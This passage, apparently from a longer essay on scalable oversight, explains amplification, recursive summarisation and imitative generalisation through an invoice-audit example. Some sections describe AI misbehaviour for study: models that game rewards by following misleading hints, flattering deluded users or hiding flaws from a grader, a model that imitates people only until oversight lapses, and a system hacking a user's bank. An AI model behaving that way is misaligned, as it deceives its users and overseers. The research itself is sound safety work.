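Distillation also discards the human steps. Christiano and colleagues expect that the finished model will generally not follow the decomposition used to train it, and may use shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They see this as an advantage, because solving the pieces separately can be much slower. But someone who wants the auditor's reasoning may not get it, because the model may reach its answer some other way, even though small human judgements define the right answer for the large file. The safest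 way to use the method for an audit would be to keep the last tree of judgements and run it instead of trusting X's one-step answer, though this would take much more computation.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the procedure on five toy problems. One was to find where an item ends up after a given number of moves, using a list that shows where each of 64 items moves next. To find the result of 40 moves, one can ask for the result of 20 moves and then ask for 20 more from there. Another was to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links.

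A model trained by amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, depending on the task. It needed fewer examples because dividing a question is much easier to learn than answering it.

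No person took part in the experiments. A hand-written algorithm did all the dividing and combining, and the simplest questions, such as where an item goes in one move, automatically received correct answers. The researchers wrote that the experiments did not show whether people can divide up interesting real tasks. The experiments did show that training can be stable when a model learns from a team made up partly of itself. Instability was a real risk because early mistakes could have fed into every later answer.

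### Short messages with pointers

An auditor who delegates the whole file can't read it aloud to a helper. Christiano's solution is to send nested messages, as in his scheme for building codes, with each inner message hidden behind a pointer. A helper might see only this:

*Is there fraud in #1?*

The helper can open #1, which might contain the words "a file in four parts" and pointers to #2, #3, #4 and #5. The helper can open those too, or pass one unopened to another helper with a question. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* points out that without pointers a group couldn't sort a list of a million items, because nobody could give the list to the first helper.

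In meta-execution, people decide what should happen next instead of working on the task directly. A simple program sends a group of helpers a request for the next action, with the state of the work hidden behind pointers. The helpers look at the parts they need and reply with an action, such as opening a message, sending a question to a new helper, or giving a final answer. The program carries out the action and sends another request. This lets many people who each see a small part of the situation decide even how to divide the audit. Each question comes with a budget of steps, and a helper who delegates part of a question must give up part of that budget, so the process must end.

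Ought, an organisation that studied how to divide up thinking, also worked out what this would involve with real workers who have 15 minutes each. If a worker waits while others answer subquestions, the wait either uses up their 15 minutes or gives them extra time to think. Ought preferred to stop the worker there and give the rest of the question to someone else, who would continue from written notes. This loses any thoughts the first worker did not write down, such as a feeling an auditor might have that something about the supplier is odd.

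### Eleven levels of auditors

Suppose that a separate auditor makes each judgement about the large file. The bottom level has 1,048,576 of them, each with four invoices. The next level has 262,144, each with four reports from the level below, and so on up to a single auditor at the top. That makes eleven levels and

(4¹¹ − 1) / 3 = 1,398,101 judgements

At a minute each, one person would need nearly twelve working years. With enough auditors working in parallel, it would take eleven minutes.

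If each judgement has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, we should expect about 1,398 wrong judgements. These do little harm if the task is to find the total and each mistake makes a subtotal 10% too high or too low. On each level, about one subtotal in a thousand is off by 10%, which changes the total by at most 0.01% on average. Over eleven levels, the average change is at most 0.11%, and less if the mistakes go in both directions. A mistake near the top does more harm, since an error in the last addition makes the whole total wrong by 10%. But the top four levels contain only 85 additions, so repeating them all would take little extra work.

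The same error rate ruins the answer to "Is any invoice fraudulent?" An auditor on a higher level should answer "yes" if any of the four reports does, so a single false alarm at the bottom can travel all the way up. If the file contains no fraud at all, the chance that the tree reports some is:

| Invoices in the file | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% |
| 256 | 8% |
| 4,096 | 74% |
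| 16,384 | 99.5% |
| 4,194,304 | 99.9% |

The last figure is below 100% only because the auditor at the top might misreport the alarm. A trial with 256 invoices would give little warning of this, because the tree would usually get the right answer.

Requiring three auditors to agree on every new alarm can reduce the expected number of false alarms from 1,398 to about 0.0014, with only about 1,400 extra judgements. But this relies on the auditors making their mistakes independently. If a legitimate kind of discount looks fraudulent to one auditor, it will probably look fraudulent to three copies of that auditor. Christiano makes the same point about persuasion in *Universality and security amplification*. If a clever argument would convince him to sabotage the group, it would also convince ten copies of him.

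Dividing the work stops some kinds of error from spreading. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model which works through a long problem in one continuous text keeps all its confused reasoning in view. When the work is divided, the system discards each helper's working and passes on only the answer, so confused reasoning in one branch can't distract the others. A wrong answer still gets through, and it is harder to catch because the recipient can't see how the helper reached it.

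### Sorting instead of summarising

Passing reports upwards won't reveal the two invoices with the same number unless the reports are enormous, for the reason given in the previous section. That limit applies when a reader has to judge from a summary and can no longer consult the original. With pointers to the original file, helpers can go back to it as often as they need.

They can find the duplicate by sorting. Each invoice starts as its own pile, and the helpers merge the piles in pairs. A helper working on a merge sees only the top number on each pile, moves the invoice with the smaller number to the new pile, and passes on pointers to what remains. After 22 rounds, all the invoices are in one sorted pile. Invoices with the same number are then next to each other, and about 4.2 million comparisons of neighbours will find them.

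Sorting takes up to 92 million comparisons, as it would for a person sorting cards, so an error rate of 0.1% could mean about 92,000 mistakes. These are easy to find. If a helper merges two ordered piles wrongly, some number in the new pile will be smaller than the one before it, which another helper can find by comparing neighbouring numbers. A suspected duplicate is even easier to check.

This procedure gets the right answer to a question that no one could answer from a short summary. But the helpers only have to say which of two numbers is smaller, so they use none of the auditor's expertise. The human contribution came from whoever designed the procedure and knew that sorting would help.

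Re-reading can also reveal the supplier with sixty scattered bills, which the helpers' summaries did not show. If the auditor at the top knows from experience to ask which suppliers have sent several bills just below the limit, helpers can sort the bills by supplier and count them.

### Could enough small steps carry out any reasoning?

Universality is the claim that enough small human steps can carry out any reasoning a person would accept. If it is false, a person with a larger mind would reach some conclusions that no number of helpers could.

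Ought observes that a group of people using subquestions and pointers can compute anything a computer can, because each helper could carry out one step of a Turing machine on one symbol. But this shows only that people can follow any program, and somebody still has to find the program and have a reason to trust it.

Christiano's case is about whether questions keep getting simpler as people divide them. In *Universality and security amplification* he measures the complexity of a question Q by how unlikely it is to come up when a person picks questions at random:

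k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability of picking Q. One way to pick a question is to choose some other question and take a subquestion that arises in answering it, and he supposes that the person does this half the time. A subquestion that arises in many different inquiries therefore comes up often and counts as simple. "When did this happen?" could belong to an inquiry about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. If each question leads to 16 subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than its parent as long as nobody could guess the parent from it with a probability of more than 1 in 32. It has to drop about five bits of information.

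The question "Do these two invoice numbers match?" easily passes this test, but "Given everything else we know about this supplier, is this bill suspicious?" may not, because answering it requires most of the original inquiry. Christiano says that his definition can't be quite right and that he expects a better one. It still gives a useful picture of the requirement that every hard question break down into simple ones that people answer well.

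Christiano and colleagues add that the division doesn't have to be efficient. Even if ten copies of a model do only 10% better than one, their combined output can still be used to train a better model, which the next round starts from. Human organisations often do much better than individuals despite rival interests and office politics, which copies of a model trained for the task would not have.

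Christiano has also described a case he finds hard. In it, a group has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each helper works for only one day and has never encountered calculus. It may be impossible for any of them to understand relativity within the day. The group would then have to explain the theory correctly although no member understands it, with the understanding somehow spread across all of them.

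He later gave a stricter version of universality, based on what other systems have learned. Suppose a neural network has learned to predict fraud from some regularity in past invoices. To be universal, a group of auditors given the same data would have to be able to work out everything the network's success implies about the invoices, so that we would never have a reason to trust the network over the group. A clever forger would be unlikely to fool auditors who met this standard, but nobody has shown that any group of people meets it.

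### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, used the relativity problem to argue against the whole scheme. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. The person could not make the replies reflect their own taste in food, because they don't know which symbols stand for which dish. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's helpers would be in the same position, and called the arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy."

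His test case was a group of agents who know arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, after which they stop. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus and that no everyday metaphor explains well enough to use. The only way he could see was for the agents to run a program for a much more intelligent system without understanding it, like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. People's good values affect only the things they understand, so the group would inherit its members' ability to follow instructions but not their values, just as the dog's kindness would not carry over to the program.

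Christiano agreed that a system made of well-meaning parts can do harm, but said he had never argued that such systems are automatically safe. In his view, a system becomes dangerous because something in it is searching for ways to achieve a harmful goal. He hoped to start with weak agents that do no such search, combine them in ways that add ability without adding such a search, and repeat. He thought the remaining disagreement was about whether people can divide up intellectual work, and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

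Yudkowsky also argued that a process that relies only on its own judgements can't improve them without limit. If a program that plays Go stops getting better when given more time, training a new program on the results of its longest runs won't help either. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he believed that this much thinking would eventually produce good enough answers, even if it were divided among people who each had only a short time.

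Sorting the invoices is a harmless example of what Yudkowsky describes. The helpers may have no idea why they are comparing numbers, but the designer understands the procedure and can prove that it works. The objection is much more serious for detecting fraud. If the helpers catch a forger by running a program that none of them understands, the answer may be correct, but we can't call it the auditor's judgement. Christiano's reply doesn't address this, because it concerns whether the program is dangerous, and a harmless program can still flag fraud by standards quite unlike the auditor's.

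But some large schemes become simple once helpers have combined the details. Suppose a company pays a second company, which pays a third, and so on through six companies until the money returns to the first. Several helpers might each establish one payment from a few invoices, and another might join the payments into a chain. The auditor at the top sees only that the money went in a circle, and understands exactly what that means. A good deal of auditing can probably be simplified this way, though inventing new mathematics may not be.

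### When the pieces become too small

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders showed that people who discussed Christiano's proposal imagined the helpers in two different ways. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person spends between 15 minutes and a day on an input and can read as much of it as time allows. In low-bandwidth oversight, a person only sees inputs from a fixed and fairly small set, and passes on everything else without seeing it.

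The inputs are kept this small for security. An invoice could contain a threat, or an argument clever enough to turn a helper against the group, and in a group of millions one corrupted helper could corrupt others. Christiano proposed allowing only inputs simple enough for a team to check for such attacks beforehand. He felt fairly safe about a set of 10⁸ possible inputs, unsafe about 10³⁰, and unsure in between. Saunders estimated that 10⁸ inputs correspond to about 10 words of ordinary English or 6 pixels of a greyscale image, and 10³⁰ to about 38 words or 24 pixels.

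This would leave very little room for an audit. If invoice numbers can take 2³² values, there are 43 times as many possible numbers as inputs in the smaller set, so a helper could not see even one complete invoice number. Helpers would have to compare invoice numbers a few digits at a time, using pointers to refer to the full numbers.

With a set this small, we could ask the person about every input once, record the answers in a lookup table, and no longer need the person. At the pace of 200,000 questions a year that Christiano used in a similar calculation, 10⁸ inputs would take one person 500 years, or 500 people one year. Saunders concluded that if a task seems impossible for a huge arrangement of lookup tables, it is also impossible for low-bandwidth helpers. People would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn from that instead of learning to reason from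 people.

A table of the auditor's verdicts on every possible file of four invoices, if anyone could make one, would perfectly preserve the auditor's judgement of such files. So a step that a table could replace may still involve judgement. Judgement is lost when the inputs are cut so small that no entry in the table requires any.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, pressed this point with the example of translation. A translator can use much of their knowledge of French only when they see a whole sentence. If each helper sees only two words, nobody can use that knowledge, and the group ends up consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss and planned to keep dividing tasks, with what he called an impoverished overseer, and to let the group recover what it needed from outside sources, including human experts.

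In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai argued that more is lost than skills like translation. To divide up a request, a person must also understand what the requester probably meant, what they would object to, and how to leave them in control. If helpers make those decisions in tiny pieces too, the group will take instructions too literally without noticing. The group could try to learn these things from outside sources, but then it is unclear why one would build the group instead of training a model on those sources. If the group learns from outside experts in large pieces, it faces the security problem again.

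Christiano replied that many such failures are mistakes rather than betrayals. Dai had imagined a system that is told to make money and hacks into the user's bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano considered this incompetence, which he expected a reasonably able system to avoid. He reserved his stronger guarantees against systems deceiving people or resisting correction. That may be the right priority for preventing catastrophes, but it is less help to someone with a file of invoices, who mostly fears incompetence.

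Another participant doubted that reasoning in small explicit steps is less human, since a person who divides a mathematical problem into steps is acting no less like a person than one who solves it by intuition. They also expected explicit reasoning with a very large budget to do better on many problems. After more thought, they moved towards a middle position because they had come to expect steps so small that only an enormous and perhaps incomprehensible structure could use them.

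In Christiano's experiment with images, a judge who can't see a picture hears two players argue about what it shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then that two lines meet at 60 degrees where the left ear should be, and the claims narrow until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds of the game, Christiano thought that an honest player could win quite easily. When that happens, the judge gets the right answer, but by steps nobody uses to recognise a cat. Dai replied that the method needs differences that people can put into words. Most of us can tell apart two people who look alike but couldn't explain how, and auditors often can't explain why an invoice looks wrong to them.

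Showing the auditor four whole invoices at a time is closer to the high-bandwidth case. The auditor can use their experience on each group, but is also exposed to whatever a forger writes on an invoice. Some input size may be large enough to allow judgement and small enough to be safe, but nobody has shown that one exists.

### Recursive summaries and recursive language models

OpenAI applied the idea to whole books in 2021. It trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At each level, people demonstrated the task by writing example summaries and judged the model's attempts by comparing them, which they could do without reading the book. Readers who knew the book gave about 5% of the model's summaries 6 out of 7, roughly the average for human-written ones, and about 15% of them 5 out of 7. Many of the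 summaries read like lists of events, possibly because whoever summarises an early section can't know which of its events will matter later.

The recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues keep the original text available instead. The system stores the input as a variable in a programming environment and gives the main model little more than the input's length and opening. The main model writes programs that can call other models inside a loop, so a few lines of code could launch all 1,048,576 bottom-level judgements in the audit. An agent that had to write out each request separately would fill its context window long before it had launched them all.

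Zhang and colleagues varied how deeply the system could delegate. At depth 0, GPT-5 could write programs but not call other models. At depth 1 it could call GPT-5-mini, and at greater depths the models it called could also write programs and call other models. One task required the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list, and another was the pair-comparison task from the previous section.

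| System | Every entry | Every pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading the list directly | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

More than half of the improvement on pairs came from writing programs, before any delegation. On single entries, programs alone did worse than reading, presumably because a program can't identify what a question is about. The gain on single entries came from giving small pieces to a model that could read them. For the auditor's file, too, one would want programs to do the sorting and counting, and a model of the auditor to judge the few invoices that the programs bring together.

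These results are good, but GPT-5 chose how to divide each list, and nobody had trained it on how people would do so. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work this way, using 1,000 examples of a larger model's work. The training improved its scores by a median of 28%. If an imitation of the auditor made the small judgements, they might be faithful to the auditor's own, but GPT-5's plan would still determine which invoices the imitation saw.

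*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the method with other models and got less encouraging results. One level of delegation raised DeepSeek v3.2's score on a task similar to the classification task from 0.0% to 42.1%. With a second level, models made endless further calls and invented facts. On a simple search for one item in a long text, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 100% to 70%, and its time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Each condition had only 20 questions and one run, so small differences would be unreliable, but these differences are large. Since GPT-5 did best on the pairs task at depth 3, extra depth probably helps only models that stop delegating at the right point.

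There is still a theoretical reason to want depth. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves that delegating to a fixed depth gives no more computational power than a single model working alone, while unlimited depth gives exponentially more. The result assumes that every step is right, so it doesn't show whether models can manage eleven levels or whether an auditor would recognise the plan.

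*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) trains small models on this pattern from the start. To work out add(square(2), square(3)), the model opens a separate call that contains only square(3), sets x to 3, and returns 9. A model trained in this way to imitate an auditor could work on a group of four at every level, however large the file, and would never face the fifth invoice that its training left out. But while the caller needs only the result 9 from square(3), a helper that has seen one of the sixty bills for $9,900 and reports "nothing suspicious" leaves out information the caller needs.

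## Learning notes that carry the lessons of a large dataset

A helper who sees one bill for $9,900 has no reason to report it. An auditor who had worked at the company for years might report it, because they would know that this supplier nearly always bills just below the limit. Helpers could know this too if they all read a few pages of background notes before looking at their invoices. But someone would have to write those notes, and nobody has read the four million invoices they should be based on.

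In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano proposed that a computer search for the notes while people judge how good they are. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, described a simpler version in *Imitative Generalisation* (2021).

### Judging notes one case at a time

Let D be a set of questions x with known answers y, and let D* be a set of new questions whose answers we want. If both sets are small, a person can read D, learn its lessons, and answer the questions in D*. If only D* is large, the person can answer a random sample of it, and a model can learn to imitate those answers and handle the rest. When D is also too large to read, Christiano gives the person a set of notes, Z, in place of D. The notes might contain a few trends, background assumptions, and estimates of important quantities.

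People then make two kinds of judgement. Prior(Z) is how likely they think the notes are to be true before anyone looks at D. P(y | x, Z) is how likely they think answer y is for a single case x, if they take the notes as true. The search looks for the notes that maximise

log Prior(Z) + the sum over D of log P(y | x, Z)

Nobody has to think about more than one case at a time. But people couldn't make these judgements for millions of cases and for every draft of the notes, so models learn to imitate them. In Barnes's version, the whole procedure goes like this:

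1. People judge how plausible various notes are, and a model learns to imitate them.
2. People judge how likely various answers are, given some notes, and a second model learns to imitate that.
3. A search uses both models to find notes with a high score. As the notes change, people supply new judgements about them, and the models train on those too.
4. People read the best notes, Z*, and use them to answer a random sample of the new cases.
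5. A final model learns to imitate those answers and handles the remaining cases.

Barnes would ask people which of two pages of notes is more plausible and train the models on these comparisons, because few people can say whether a page has a one in a thousand or a one in a million chance of being true.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes's example is a set of dog photographs. The people labelling them know what dogs look like but not the names of the breeds. Every husky in D happens to be on snow, while some in the new photographs are on grass. One possible note is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. Another is that a photograph shows a husky if its bottom half has many white pixels.

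Suppose D has 100 photographs, 20 of huskies on snow and 80 of other breeds on grass. A reader who accepts either note gives the correct answer to "Is this a husky?" a probability of 95% every time. Before seeing the photographs, people give the wolf note a 1 in 100 chance of being true and the white-pixel note a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. A blank page assumes nothing, so its prior is 1, but its reader can only guess. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

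| Notes | log Prior(Z) | Fit to D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
| White pixels in the bottom half | −13.8 | −5.1 | −18.9 |
| Blank page | 0 | −69.3 | −69.3 |

The photographs rule out the blank page but fit both notes equally well. The human prior makes one note 10,000 times more probable than the other. Shown a husky on grass, a person with the more probable note gives "husky" a probability of 95%. With the other note, they would give it 5%, and would also mistake a poodle on snow for a husky.

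A neural network trained directly on D could learn either of the same two rules, and Barnes sees no reason to expect its inductive bias to favour the sensible one. Under the scheme, a person sees the rules and chooses between them. The auditor's demonstrations on four invoices fitted both "at least two" and "at least half", but an auditor reading either rule for a file of four million invoices would probably find it absurd.

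The human prior can be wrong, but in this example the data can overrule it fairly easily. If white pixels did define a husky, each photograph of a wolf-like dog on grass labeled "not a husky" would lower the wolf note's score by 2.9 points, so it would take four such photographs to close the gap of 9.2.

### What the notes could tell an auditor

To use the scheme on the large file, let x be an invoice with the amount hidden and y the amount. Suppose the search tries adding the sentence "Supplier 812 nearly always bills about $9,900". An auditor who hasn't seen the file gives this a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true, so adding it lowers the score by 9.2 points. But the sentence would raise the probability the auditor gives to an amount near $9,900 from about 1% to 80%. That adds 4.4 points per invoice, or about 263 points for the supplier's sixty invoices, so the search keeps the sentence.

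No helper has to see two of the bills together, because the gains from separate bills add up. Nobody has to know beforehand which bills were fraudulent either. The notes are improved by using them to predict amounts, which the file records, and the auditor can then use them to judge something the file doesn't record, such as whether the supplier's next bill is suspicious. With these numbers, though, a supplier with two such bills would be left out of the notes, because the gain would be only 8.8 points. A few pages also couldn't hold the four million invoice numbers needed to recognise a duplicate.

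Christiano's scheme gives notes credit only for the predictions that people can make with them. A simpler method is to train a model to predict the amounts and explain its predictions, and to penalise explanations that sound suspicious. But the model might explain its predictions in a way that doesn't match how it made them.

### The person the scheme imitates

Barnes describes the final model as approximating how a person would answer if they had looked at all the data in D. This is a claim about an idealised person, and Bayes' rule makes it exact. If the cases are independent once we know the notes, the probability the person should give the notes after seeing D is proportional to

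Prior(Z) × the product over D of P(y | x, Z)

*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later analysis of the scheme, points out that Christiano's score is the logarithm of this quantity, so maximising one also maximises the other. Z* is therefore the set of notes that the person would consider most likely to be true if they could update perfectly on every case.

Nobody who read four million invoices would update their beliefs perfectly, and the reading might change their standards. The scheme largely avoids both problems because its readers remain ordinary auditors who have read a few extra pages. It can also correct some of the auditors' habits. If the recorded totals include sales tax, an auditor who always forgets the tax will predict them badly, so the notes will include the sentence "totals include 8% tax" because it improves the predictions.

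Using only the best notes can give a different answer from weighing all the possibilities. Suppose that, after seeing D, the ideal person would give three sets of notes probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The first set implies that a bill is innocent, and the other two imply that it is fraudulent. Someone using only the best set would clear the bill, but someone who weighed all three would think fraud more likely than not. Christiano wanted Z to express uncertainty, for instance by giving a range for a quantity instead of one value. Prior(Z) would then measure how far the notes depart from what the person believed before. *Notes on Learning the Prior* says it is difficult to see how the procedures people have actually described could produce more than a single best set.

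Christiano conceded a larger shortfall, which is that the forecasts would be "human-level" only in a restrictive sense. Someone who had spent years practising on D would do better than someone who had read a few pages about it. An auditor with ten years' experience, for example, notices things faster than someone who has only read a list of true statements about suppliers, and notices things the auditor would not have thought to write down. Christiano's remedy is richer notes and better ways to use them, which would have to make up for the missing practice.

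### Does the model's own bias come back?

People still answer only a sample of the new cases, and a neural network has to predict their answers to the rest. One reader of Christiano's post asked whether the same problem recurs at this step, since that network also has a strange inductive bias.

Christiano replied that the bias matters much less when a model is used on the same kind of cases it was trained on. People use the notes to label a random sample drawn from D* itself. If huskies on grass make up a tenth of the new photographs, they will make up about a tenth of the sample. People therefore generalize from snow to grass themselves, and the network only has to interpolate between their answers. The same is true of the two models used in the search, as long as people keep supplying judgements about the current notes.

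This makes the standard result on imitation applicable again. The error rate of roughly 0.2% worked out earlier for 10,000 answers from auditors would mean nearly 8,000 disagreements in a file of 4,194,304 invoices.

A bound on the average does little to prevent rare failures. Another reader imagined that people answer N questions and the model then answers 10N more. If the model gives a disastrous answer at random, once in every 10N questions on average, it has about a 90% chance of giving none during the N training questions and a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano accepted this, and said that something else, such as deliberately searching for inputs that make the model fail, would have to deal with it. He also expected an image classifier trained by his scheme to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered slightly to fool it.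 He argued that without the notes we wouldn't know which answers were right, so searching for failures couldn't help.

That seems a fair division of the problem, but much depends on what counts as "the same kind of cases". A forger who learns how the audit works will change next year's invoices. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that real data never come from a fixed source, and that a model might be able to detect the date, or that nobody will correct it any longer. If it imitated people only as a means to some other end, a random sample taken during training might not reveal this. A weak model raises a more ordinary difficulty. Barnes notes that if it can't learn to imitate the judgements even with plenty of examples, its answers will reflect a mixture of the people's abilities and its own.

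The second model might also learn facts about D itself, which would make poor notes look good. Christiano answered that its training gives it no reason to, because it learns to predict what people would say given the notes rather than what is true. A fact about D therefore helps only if it is in the notes. This holds if the model imitates people accurately, but a search through many drafts may also find ones whose effect on people the model overestimates. Barnes's third step uses new human judgements to correct such mistakes.

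### Skills that don't fit into words

Written instructions are a poor way to teach someone to recognise a dog. Barnes thinks that showing people examples is probably much easier than describing breeds, and that checking features one by one may work less well than people's unconscious recognition. The notes could include diagrams, but it is less clear what would help with a task like protein folding, for which people have no natural talent. Searching over text also wouldn't find a sentence that conveys an auditor's feeling that an invoice looks wrong.

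Barnes suggests that Z could instead be a neural network with written labels on its parts, such as one identifying neuron 327 as a detector of dog ears. A blind person could then classify photographs by checking which detectors were active. With text alone, they would have to follow instructions for calculating the edges of objects from individual pixels. The search for Z could start from a network already trained on D, which would contain many useful detectors, and adjust the network and its labels together.

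The labels might be wrong. For example, a snow detector labelled "husky" would fit D perfectly. Barnes hopes that the human prior would count against this label, because a person could see that snow activated the "husky" output and that ears, tail and coat did not. It is uncertain whether people could understand enough of the connections in a network with millions of parts to make that judgement.

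This version resembles an earlier proposal, Microscope AI, in which researchers train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves without running the network on a task. As Barnes points out, both need to represent everything the network knows in a form people can understand. Microscope AI tries to extract this representation after training, while imitative generalisation searches for it directly. The OpenAI team that built a collection of visualisations of image networks learned a lot about dog breeds from it, which is encouraging, but they learned far less than those networks knew.

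### Notes too long to read

The lessons of a large dataset may fill much more than a few pages, and Christiano imagined a library of books about the world. A person judging one invoice would need only the relevant passages. Two models could debate what to predict, each citing passages that support its case, or the person could use amplification to delegate the reading.

If the library were too long to write down, another model could produce any part of it on request. Christiano doubted that this would work for one continuous text trillions of words long, and preferred a tree of ideas that unpack step by step, like his nested codes. The search would then change a compact code that determined the tree's contents.

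He later became less optimistic about this. The weights of an ordinary network trained on D already compress D's lessons, and the notes have to compete with that network, so he came to expect the notes to be similar to the network in size and structure. If a network had seven billion parameters and the notes needed a word for each, reading them at 250 words a minute would take well over 200 working years.

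Short notes have an obvious advantage over searching the dataset D directly, because learning from D happens once and every later judgement can use the result. The advantage is much less clear when the notes are so long that helpers must search them like an enormous library. Christiano's answer to why the helpers shouldn't just search D was that somebody would still have to decide what to do with it, and would have to learn at least as much from it as an ordinary network does. For example, helpers given four million invoices would still have to work out what to learn from them.

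### How plausible are a thousand claims at once?

A person can use long notes by reading only the parts that bear on the case, but to judge Prior(Z) they need to know how likely all of the notes are to be true together. If the notes contain 1,000 independent claims, each 99% likely, the chance that they are all true is about 0.004%. If the notes instead repeat one such claim in 1,000 different wordings, the chance is 99%. A contradiction anywhere in the notes makes the chance zero.

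Real notes would be somewhere in between. In *Learning the smooth prior*, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, imagines four sentences that compare huskies to wolves in slightly different words, each with a probability of 0.9. Their joint probability is also about 0.9. Adding "tomatoes are usually red", also at 0.9, lowers it to about 0.8. A model could also write a long series of sentences that changes gradually from huskies to tomatoes. Each sentence would be closely related to its neighbours, so we couldn't sort them into separate groups or assume that each claim depends on only a few others.

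Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought a debate might settle the matter. One side puts the probability of the notes at 10⁻³⁰, from 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other side puts the second half at 10⁻¹¹, for a total of 10⁻²⁴. They keep dividing the part they dispute until they reach a single sentence. Irving objected that this seemed to assume that the probability of the whole could be computed from the probabilities of pairs of claims. Shah replied that the last sentence would have to be judged in light of all the others, which a person couldn't do at once, so further debate would be needed. Irving didn't know what that debate would look like, and took this as some evidence that a workable version might not exist.

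People usually cope by arguing from a few statements at a time. Irving hoped that something similar would work here, so that the probability of the whole could be computed from the probabilities of small groups of claims. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses rolls of a four-sided die to show that this can't be literally true. The same example works with four employees, one of whom, with equal probability, is the forger:

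| Three claims about the forger | Chance that any given pair is true | Chance that all three are true |
|---|---|---|
| Ann or Bob; Ann or Carl; Ann or Dana | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Ann or Bob; Ann or Carl; Bob or Carl | 1/4 | 0 |

Someone who checked only pairs could not tell the consistent set from the impossible one. Checking larger groups would catch this case, but similar examples exist for groups of any size.

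Contradictory claims may also be far apart. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that government stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic, meaning that it responds strongly to price, and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply is inelastic. A model could defend the stimulus to one person and the minimum wage to another, and neither would notice the contradiction.

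Christiano pointed out that the search needs only a comparison between two drafts, which is easier to judge than an absolute probability. This helps when the drafts differ in one claim that has little to do with the rest. If the claim affects hundreds of others, the person comparing the drafts has to think about all of them. Irving hoped that a margin for error would stop clever arguments from exploiting the assumption about small groups if it was slightly false. He said he wasn't sure the scheme works.

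### Replacing weights with readable prompts

Searching for better notes is awkward because text has no gradient, the calculation ordinary training uses to determine which way to adjust each weight. Christiano suggested having people propose notes or changes to them, training a model to imitate the proposals, and searching among the model's suggestions. Language models can now make such proposals without special training, and researchers have used them to improve prompts, the instructions given to a model before a task.

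In *Verbalized Machine Learning*, Xiao, Bamler and colleagues (2024) treated a prompt as the only part of a model that could change. One language model used the prompt to make predictions. Another took ten examples at a time, compared the predictions with the correct answers, and rewrote the prompt. With 100 training examples per task and Llama 3 70B, this method solved simple problems such as fitting a line or a curve to points. The prompts came to describe the pattern in the data, and the researchers could add what they already knew as another sentence.

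Searching over text can compete with changing the weights on harder tasks too. *GEPA* (Agrawal et al., 2025) introduced a method in which a model attempts some tasks, a language model reads the attempts and proposes a better prompt, and the best prompts go on to further rounds. Across six tasks, this beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by an average of 6 percentage points and by as much as 19, while using up to 35 times fewer attempts. These results weaken the objection that good notes would be much harder to find than good weights, at least for lessons that fit in a prompt.

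GEPA can also extract lessons that nobody supplied. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), models could ask for hidden information through a special channel. The optimised prompts for a small model, Qwen3-4B, instead contained rules for deciding successfully from visible features of the task. Neither the model's input nor the optimiser's feedback included the label "unsafe". The researchers tested the prompts on new episodes.

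Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested whether such prompts reveal bad lessons. They built three tasks in which a model could earn reward by cheating:

- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward went to models that followed it.
- Simulated users described delusions, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI but not with sceptical ones.
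- The model made chains of linked words, such as "rock", "roll" and "dice", then criticised its own work for a grader, who was easier to fool if the model admitted no flaws.

The researchers trained some models by reinforcement learning and used GEPA to write prompts for others. Among models that cheated at similar rates, the prompts described the cheating more reliably than the trained models' written reasoning did. One prompt for the second task included instructions to look for signs that a user had followed advice without checking it, and to confirm that user's suspicions. When they had a language model remove such instructions, cheating fell and performance on the real goal generally improved. In Christiano's scheme, the human prior would be used to filter out such instructions during the search instead of afterwards.

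A commenter on the work noted that it strongly resembles imitative generalisation and knew of no earlier experiments on that scheme. The results support the hope that people can read and correct what a search has learned, but they also show two of the difficulties Barnes expected. In two of the three tasks, no prompt achieved as much reward as reinforcement learning, possibly because some strategies are hard to put into words. Showing the optimiser examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap.

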